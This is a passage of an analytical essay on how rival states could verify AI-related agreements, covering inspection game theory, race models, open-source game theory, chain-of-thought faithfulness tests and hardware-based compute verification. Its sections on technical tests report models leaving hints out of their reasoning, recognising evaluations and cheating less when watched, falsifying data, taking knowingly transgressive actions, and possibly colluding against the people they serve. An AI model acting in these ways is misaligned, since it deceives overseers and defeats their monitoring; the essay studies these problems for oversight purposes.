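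Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may improve A's prospects in a war. B can always expel them and then try to arm, which is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 − 1 = 35 to B. B will therefore keep a deal only if it leaves A at most 65. If adequate inspections would raise the value of a war to A from 60 to more than 65, A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. B would then be foolish to admit the inspectors, so no deal is possible.

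Coe and Vaynman find that the two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether the inspected side was complying. However tempting it was to cheat, that side could accept inspections strict enough to make a deal possible. The obstacle in their model is that the inspecting side cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. They show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

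After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the country's weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so giving inspectors access could have endangered him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of such places. American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

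This case supports the theory only in part, because the trade-off explains Iraq's refusal better than it explains how American officials interpreted it. In the model, each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but senior American officials largely failed to see why inspections frightened Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and were easy for spies to count. The powers could not agree to limit armies and aircraft. Civilian factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such a limit. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of military supplies were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

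The Cold War case is more encouraging. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. They later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round of talks, they asked instead for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. The two sides signed a treaty, but their relations were improving anyway, so the new procedure may not fully explain the agreement.

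Some technologies make the trade-off worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks unlike anything civilian. AI is more like a cyber weapon, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a chatbot or training a model to attack power grids. Inspectors would have to examine the computations, perhaps on machines that also hold valuable model weights, customers' data or military projects. Ways of proving compliance without revealing these secrets would ease the problem.

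Uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### When rivals learn how close they are

A might also learn how advanced B's AI is, and this can be dangerous even if A has no plans to attack. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a technology race in 2016, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later generalised it. In the model, two states of differing capability are developing a powerful technology, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is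 worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures how much a state minds losing, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose both states know that the leader is ahead in capability by Δ. The laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − η)s, where s is the leader's safety. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth about s − Δ. To keep the laggard from overtaking, the leader must hold its own safety to at most Δ/η. If η is 0.9, the leader can be completely safe with a lead of 0.9, but the chance of disaster is 50% with a lead of 0.45 and 90% with a lead of 0.09.

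When capabilities are secret, neither state can tell whether its rival is close behind, so each decides how careful to be based on its own capabilities. More capable states are more careful because they expect to win. The worst risks then arise only when both states happen to have low capabilities. Publishing capabilities can therefore make the race more dangerous when the states are very hostile and their capabilities could differ widely.

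Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the better performer always wins, and add a measure of decisiveness, m, which sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chances. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when m is 1, and about 95% of the time when m is 6. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners. Publishing capabilities then makes the race safer on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In an example with η at 0.9, openness became the more dangerous policy only when m rose above 6. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months would settle an AI race therefore has more reason to fear openness about capabilities than someone who expects luck to matter.

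The historical examples in the paper are less convincing than the mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviets had backed up their claims. But the Soviets had no such lead to prove, and the Americans kept building after they learned the truth, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, fits the model better. The Americans had not been hurrying their own satellite programme, but they launched a satellite within four months of seeing the Soviets succeed.

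Neither model includes an agreement. Each state chooses its level of safety without seeing the other's and has no chance to respond, so the results apply to revealing capabilities, not compliance. An audit could in principle report only whether B had kept its promise, but in practice it is hard to reveal compliance without also revealing capabilities. If A learned that B's model had failed a test for dangerous abilities, A would also learn how advanced the model was.

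B may also find it hard to stay silent once it can prove things about itself. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that knows whether a defender is strong or weak. If the defender is strong, the AI has a reason to prove it publicly, because the attacker will then stay away. An attacker who understands this will take silence as a sign of weakness. The defender could be better off without the AI, or with one committed in advance to revealing nothing.

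### Programs that read each other

Several of these problems would disappear if a state could make a conditional promise that it was unable to break. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if B promises to show restraint whatever happens, A gets 5 by racing. If B promises restraint only as long as A shows it too, A gets 4 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also notes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma, while an unconditional one is not.

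Two conditional promises can leave each side waiting for the other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way around this, in which each player hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 4. A player who submits anything else gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

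This program would not cooperate with another that behaved identically but contained an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't require matching code. It cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do in return. The small probability keeps the two from simulating each other forever. At 5%, the chain of simulations would end after 20 steps on average.

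DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to secrets. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory, and the first doesn't know that the second has a strong army. The second could prove it by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country would gain 1 from a sneak attack on the weak point and lose 2 from one on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and be certain to gain 1. A strong second country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

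If both countries acted through programs, one could reveal its secrets only to a program bound to accept a fair division and not to attack the weak point they exposed. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional disclosure makes every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, so long as each side gets at least what it could secure while the other punished it. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Conditional disclosure would remove the obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model, because the country that learned the secrets could bind itself not to exploit them.

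States are far from being able to do this. As with treaty-following agents, B would have to prove which program was in use, and revealing the code might expose B's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could send copies of themselves into a sealed computing environment, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither the institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency or powers of commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

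Even if openness were practical, it might not always be welcome. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work by Kovařík and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible. A state would have more reason to threaten a rival if it could confirm in advance that the rival would give in.

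In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They used eight simple programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including one that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also varied the level of confidence a program needed to cooperate, and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

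When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14, and when they required certainty, only complete transparency was enough. These figures depend on the eight programs and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

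Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) derive a similar switching point in *Parametric Open Source Games* for players that adjust their behaviour gradually instead of choosing from a fixed set of programs. Selfish learning starts to lead towards cooperation once each player's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's.

Sharing a large amount of information may still not help rivals cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the possible stable outcomes are the same as if the players could see nothing. Their example is outside testing, which misses whatever a program does on inputs the testers did not try. Likewise, giving A thousands of pages about B's models would not help if B could write the same pages while cheating.

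The researchers themselves worry that transparency could make AI systems too good at cooperating with each other. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and systems that can read each other might instead cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve. The experiments use "cooperation" as a stand-in for this kind of collusion. If two governments opened their AI agents to each other's agents, they might make it easier for the agents to collude against both governments.

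### Experiments with language models

The programs in these studies are far simpler than a modern AI model, but models can write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read them. They gave various models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

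The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs that played each other in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect coloured coins on a grid, and each player loses two points when its opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Each match had ten stages, and the researchers ran every match-up ten times. Between stages, an agent could read its opponent's latest program and rewrite its own, and the programs could also read each other's code as they played. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive their opponents when it helped.

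The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much higher than those opponents. The cooperative agents lost a few points to both of the other types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score always did, so the ability to read code did not reliably favour honest agents.

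These results can't show how much of the cooperation came from openness, because they compare types of agent rather than open code with hidden code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which agents learned by trial and error and could see each other's workings, but did not settle on cooperation. In their own experiment, the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs came to rely on simple rules for responding to the opponent's previous moves. Players can follow such rules without seeing any code.

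## Technical tests: does an AI system's account of its decision match what it did?

Nobody can read a modern AI model's weights the way those programs read each other's code. To find out why one of B's models made a particular decision, A's inspector has to use indirect evidence: the model's explanation afterwards, its written reasoning, measurements of its internal activity, or its behaviour under test.

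*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence an outsider might see by how far it is from the model's computation. Internal activity is closest, followed by the raw written reasoning, the developer's summary of that reasoning, and finally the explanation shown to users. Each step can lose or distort information. For example, a summary might omit the points where the model hesitated or corrected itself, making a doubtful decision look confident. B would probably be most willing to share the explanation shown to users and least willing to allow measurements of internal activity, which require access to the weights or to a machine running them.

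### Explanations given afterwards

Anyone who can use a model can ask it why it gave an answer. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. Tools such as LIME and SHAP, which Vasile recommends, run the model many times on altered inputs to see how its output changes, so they don't depend on the model's explanation.

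An inspector who can rerun the model can test its explanation. Suppose B's system flagged one of A's ships as a threat, and its explanation was that the ship had switched off its transponder, which broadcasts a ship's identity. The inspector could run the system again on the same data, changed only to show the transponder on. If the system no longer flagged the ship, the transponder mattered, though other things may have mattered too. If it still flagged the ship, the explanation was at best incomplete. An inspector who had only a saved copy of the explanation could not run this test.

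### Written reasoning

Written reasoning has a better claim to be evidence, because the model produces it before the answer and can use what it has written so far. Even so, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can misrepresent the computation, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
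- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words themselves don't reflect that computation. Researchers alter or delete parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse.
- The exact choice of words may carry information that a reader cannot see. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model's performance drops.

The best-known experiments use planted cues. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably helped cause the switch, so a faithful account would mention it, but the models' reasoning often left it out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the disclosure rate was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Earlier work had found the same problem in models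 that were not trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged the examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. Both changes influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned either one.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its written reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer shown to the user in 0.5%, in both in 32.3%, and in neither in 11.8%. An inspector who could read the raw reasoning would therefore have learned of the hint in about 88% of cases, and one who saw only the answers in about 33%.

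These figures are strong evidence for giving inspectors the raw text, but they probably overstate how useful it would be. The experimenters knew which influence to look for because they had planted it, while A's inspector would be looking for influences that nobody had listed. A hint can also appear in a model's text without any indication of how much it affected the decision.

Results from a frontier model are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second AI model reads Astra's written reasoning and judges, for example, whether a planted change influenced Astra's answer. In two of the tests, the change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". In one of these two, on health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's had, so an inspector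 could have learned more from the answers than from the reasoning.

Most of the overall decline occurred simply because Astra writes less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, and in several tests the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. Astra can also do far more without any written reasoning. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Written reasoning is still useful, since monitors that could read it did substantially better in OpenAI's tests than monitors that saw only the model's actions. But inspectors have less to read when a model can do more without writing its reasoning down.

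Developers have reason to keep the raw text private, because competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit outside access to qualified people, such as embedded evaluators and accredited researchers. Several developers have already given METR, a non-profit evaluator, their internal models' raw reasoning under agreed terms.

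According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers in July 2025 to build standard tests of how well outsiders can monitor written reasoning and to publish the results. When Davies and Bearman reviewed those three companies' disclosures in October 2026, none reported a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differed too much for easy comparison. All three had reported that their newest models were becoming harder to monitor in at least some respects. Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure will help, because a developer may hesitate to commit resources to readable reasoning unless it knows that its competitors are doing the same. In a discouraging early case, OpenAI disclosed that its model Astra had become harder to monitor, drew heavy criticism and released it anyway.

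### Measurements inside the model

An inspector who doubts the written reasoning might examine the model's internal activity, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Researchers often do this by training a probe, a simple program that predicts from those numbers whether some idea is present, such as "this code has a security flaw". They can then remove the corresponding pattern from the activity and see whether the output changes.

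Li and colleagues tried both on DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, using 200 tasks in which the model judged whether a piece of code was vulnerable to attack. Their probes detected from the internal activity whether the model's reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but programs given only the text did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning when the researchers took the measurements, so the probes may have picked up only the text, in which case their scores would not show that the written reasoning was faithful.

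Removing the pattern for "identifies a flaw" changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), but it suggests that the pattern helped to cause the verdicts.

Even then, an inspector would not know whether the reasoning was good. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's grade for DeepSeek-14B's work matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas grading everything "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an account of a memory error that could not have happened. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material, so the task was hard but feasible.

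A second study by the same team had the opposite result. A monitor could tell which of a model's answers had been changed by a hint attributed to an authority, but a rule based only on the final answer worked equally well. Seven kinds of internal analysis found no cause confined to a small part of the network. The cause may have been spread more widely, or the methods may have missed it.

Developers have applied similar methods to frontier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. A finding like this could let an inspector distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation, which the action alone might not reveal.

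Internal measurements can also detect things the model never writes down. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes Anthropic's tests of an earlier model. In about 29% of sessions, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the session as a test without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed that activity, the model was slightly but consistently more likely to cooperate with misuse and to deceive people.

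In 2026, interpretability researchers could show that a frontier model represented a particular idea and that changing the representation changed the model's behaviour. They could not list every cause of a decision. They also could not prove that a model had no hidden aim, because their tools might have missed it. A would also have to trust measurements taken by B's engineers, unless B let a rival's engineers work with its most valuable model.

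### When a model recognises a test

Testing behaviour needs the least access, because an inspector only supplies inputs and records outputs. But a model may behave well only while being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls this a threat to "inference validity", meaning what one can legitimately conclude from a measurement.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that asked nine frontier models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best score was 0.83 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed AI agents at work. Recognising a test also affects how a model behaves. One model misbehaved covertly more often when OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning.

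*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment suggesting that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. On a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

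Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

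Tests are less informative the more often the model recognises them. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's model is unsafe, meaning that it misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes to be real. A safe model never misbehaves. If an unsafe model would recognise none of the tests, passing 500 of them lowers the chance that B's model is unsafe to about 0.2%. If an unsafe model would recognise a random half of the tests and behave well in those, the chance falls only to 2%, though A could make up the difference with more tests. If an unsafe model would recognise every test, the chance stays at 20% however many B's model passes. The same is true if it would recognise only some tests but they are the ones that matter, such as simulated wars.

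Anthropic has tried to measure directly whether its models recognise that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that internal measurements linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company barely estimates how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers don't know how far to discount the audit.

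More realistic tests might help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from actual use, and measured how often the judge mistook the audit for the real one. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI reached 42.6% for Astra by replaying more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. In this simulation, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than its predecessor, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, although the models could have recognized a test without saying so in writing.

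OpenAI could do this because it had records of real use. A would need B's records, and for a military system those would be among B's most closely guarded secrets. B may also have very few records, since crises are rare.

### An adviser that recommends against an alert

Suppose A holds a large military exercise near B's border. B's AI adviser recommends against putting B's forces on alert, and B's commanders follow the advice. B later gives A's inspector the adviser's log, its written reasoning and its model specification, as evidence that the adviser is cautious and won't overreact in the next crisis.

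The log lists the inputs and the recommendation. If it is genuine and complete, it proves that the system advised restraint when it received those inputs. It doesn't prove that B normally uses this model, which is a separate technical problem, and it doesn't show why the system gave that advice.

According to the written reasoning, the troop movements matched an exercise that A had announced. The inspector can confirm that A announced the exercise and that the adviser received the notice, but can be less sure that the notice caused the recommendation. Suppose the inputs also included a message from one of B's generals calling an alert premature, which the reasoning never mentions. The hint experiments give the inspector good reason to worry that the message influenced the recommendation anyway. If the message was decisive, the adviser might recommend an alert under a more aggressive general,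 and A would have drawn the wrong lesson from the adviser's restraint.

The inspector can't settle this point from the three documents alone, but could do so by rerunning the model with and without the message. If the model advised against an alert in 95 of 100 runs with the message and 40 of 100 without it, the general's opinion mattered a great deal, regardless of the stated reasoning. If it did so in 95 runs either way, the inspector could largely rule out the general's influence in this case, but not every other hidden cause.

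The model specification might require the adviser to recommend an alert only when two independent sources confirm a threat. This shows what B says it intended and gives the inspector a standard to test against, but it doesn't prove that training produced a model that follows the rule. A single recommendation not to issue an alert is weak evidence that it did, because a model without the rule might have given the same advice.

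The three documents are not independent, so their agreement may reassure the inspector more than it should. If B trained the adviser on its specification, the adviser may have learned to write reasoning that matches the specification regardless of what drives its recommendations.

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that it is often impossible to say whether a foreign policy decision was right, because governments hide their intentions and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A has an advantage here because it knows that it was not planning to attack, and therefore that the adviser judged this case correctly. In harder cases, A could not easily share what it knows without revealing its own plans.

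### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

A might not need to know why the adviser makes its recommendations, as long as it behaves reliably within agreed limits. Maas and Olasunkanmi take a similar view of treaty-following agents. A also could not get a full explanation today, so any agreement that required one would be impossible.

This reply works well for narrow tasks. Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing foreign policy work into small parts that people can evaluate separately and then recombine. One part of the adviser's job might be to decide whether a radar track matches a flight that A has announced. The two countries could assemble thousands of tracks with known answers and measure the adviser's error rate. The adviser's ability to recognize tests would matter less, because a test track could look exactly like a real one.

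Testing works less well for the recommendation as a whole. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the adviser would wrongly recommend an alert in fewer than one crisis in 10,000, the two countries would need to run about 30,000 realistic simulated crises without a failure, and would have to agree on the right answer to each. The calculation also assumes that the adviser treats simulated crises like real ones. The countries might have to repeat the tests after an update. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its account of Astra, noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

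Limits outside the model are easier to check. B could keep the adviser disconnected from the systems that put forces on alert and require two officers to approve any change in alert level. A's inspector could examine the wiring and the procedures without understanding the model. This would give A better grounds for relying on B, unless the officers approved whatever the adviser recommended. A record of how often they had overruled it would help A judge whether they did, but B might be even less willing to show a rival how its commanders make decisions than how its AI does.

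## Technical tests: can a rival check which AI ran without learning its secrets?

Even if A's inspector is satisfied with the AI model that advises B's military, B could use a different model in the next crisis, so A needs to know which models B's computers run. B will allow such a check only if A cannot use it to learn the models' weights, customers' data or the questions that B's armed forces ask.

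Baker and colleagues divide each of their two verification tasks into two parts. For declared work, A needs evidence that the stated model produced the stated outputs and has the required properties, such as a passing test score. For undeclared work, A must account for everything B's known data centres do and rule out hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips.

### Six sources of evidence

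Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that depend on equipment and three that depend on people. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

The first layer uses security features inside AI chips, mainly secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report on the software in its enclave. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a genuine chip signed the report. B could load a model into an enclave, and A could use the report to confirm that the model was an approved one without seeing its weights.

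If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its own keys, the reports prove nothing. This weakness is serious between the United States and China because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the best-known enclaves, are all American. China might suspect a back door, while the United States might fear that China could extract the secret numbers from chips it holds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes NVIDIA's enclave as the most relevant, because it is on the AI chip itself, but says such enclaves need more research before regulators or treaty partners could depend on them.

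The second layer is network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what B declared. B could add them to chips it already owns. Baker and colleagues give the example of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are devices vetted by both sides and placed beside the AI chips. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around each chip. Some equipment that can check a rule can also enforce it, for example by stopping a computation, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

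A third layer estimates how hard a data centre is working, usually from its power use. If B's declared work should draw 70 megawatts and the meters show 100, A would ask what the rest was for. Such estimates are rough. The start-up Lucid Computing, in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, aims for an error of no more than 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, which by Barnett's estimate may be enough to train a frontier model.

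Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it. If B limits the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, though staff who helped hide a violation may lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. A's intelligence agencies could also look for violations without B's permission, but this is more hostile than an agreed inspection, and a neutral country would struggle to confirm their findings.

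Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the equipment-based layers until research makes substantial progress, while the other layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. The layers are also not fully independent, because taps and power meters at known sites would all miss a data centre that A did not know about.

### One check from start to finish

The most detailed designs rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. B can therefore give A the hash of a record and keep the record itself secret. If B later alters the record, its hash will no longer match the one A holds.

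Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, follows one request through a system of this kind. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which invites experts to find its mistakes. Applied to the promise between A and B, the check would work roughly as follows:

1. When a model passes the agreed tests, B gives A a hash of its weights, and the two states add it to a list of approved models.
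2. Taps on the cables of B's data centre copy everything that enters or leaves, including users' requests and the model's answers, and send A only the hashes. B keeps the full records, with a note of the model and settings behind each answer.
3. Later, A picks some of the hashes at random.
4. B feeds the matching records into a sealed cluster of computers at its site, which both sides have secured. The computers confirm that the records match A's hashes, then rerun the stated model on the same requests.
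5. If the answers match and the model is on the list, the cluster releases a pass. A learns nothing else.

If B cannot produce a record, or the record does not match its hash, B has failed the check. A different answer is harder to interpret, because B may have lied about the model or a machine may have malfunctioned. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If A treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if A accepted every excuse, B could disguise cheating as faults. Cankaya's overview calls for the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to settle whether a mismatch was an error or deception, but leaves the details open.

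### How many records A has to check

If A checks a random 1% of the records, each false record has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The chance of catching at least one of 300 false records is therefore 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 30 false records it is 26%, and with one it is 1%. If B falsified 30 records every month, A would have a 95% chance of catching at least one within ten months.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter B. Checking 1% of records gives that chance only if B falsifies at least 41, so B would still gain by cheating if 40 were enough for its purpose. Forty false records of chatbot answers would rarely matter much, but if each record covered a day's training on thousands of chips, 40 might hide an important part of a new model's training.

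B has to hand over its hashes before it can tell which ones A will pick. Otherwise, it could falsify only the others. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn against starting the checks before the work is finished, because B might see a pattern in A's early choices and cheat where A seems less likely to look.

Sampling covers only the work that B logged. If B runs a secret model on machines without taps, A would not find it even by checking every record.

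### Computers that neither side has to share

The sealed cluster handles B's secrets, and A depends on its verdict, so both sides will care who built it. Inspecting the chips would not rule out sabotage. Cankaya's overview cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts. The change added no circuits and left the layout intact, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

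Cankaya proposes that each side install its own computer in the sealed cluster. Both computers receive the same records, and nothing leaves until their results match. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as splitters that divide the light in an optical cable. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

A splitter gives B an exact copy of everything A's equipment sends, so B can confirm that it contains only hashes or verdicts. B's equipment then retransmits the signal on its own schedule, in case the original timing carries a hidden message. A second splitter lets A confirm that B did not change the contents.

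A could still get a little information out by having its computer deliberately give a wrong verdict. Each disagreement would convey one bit, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. The design also assumes that each side makes its own chips, since Cankaya treats any other chip as untrustworthy. That may suit the United States and China, but a country without an advanced chip industry would have no computer of its own to install.

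Cryptography might remove the need for a sealed cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, B could prove that a particular model had produced an answer, without revealing the model. But these proofs take a lot of computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and needed 388 seconds to prove a single run.

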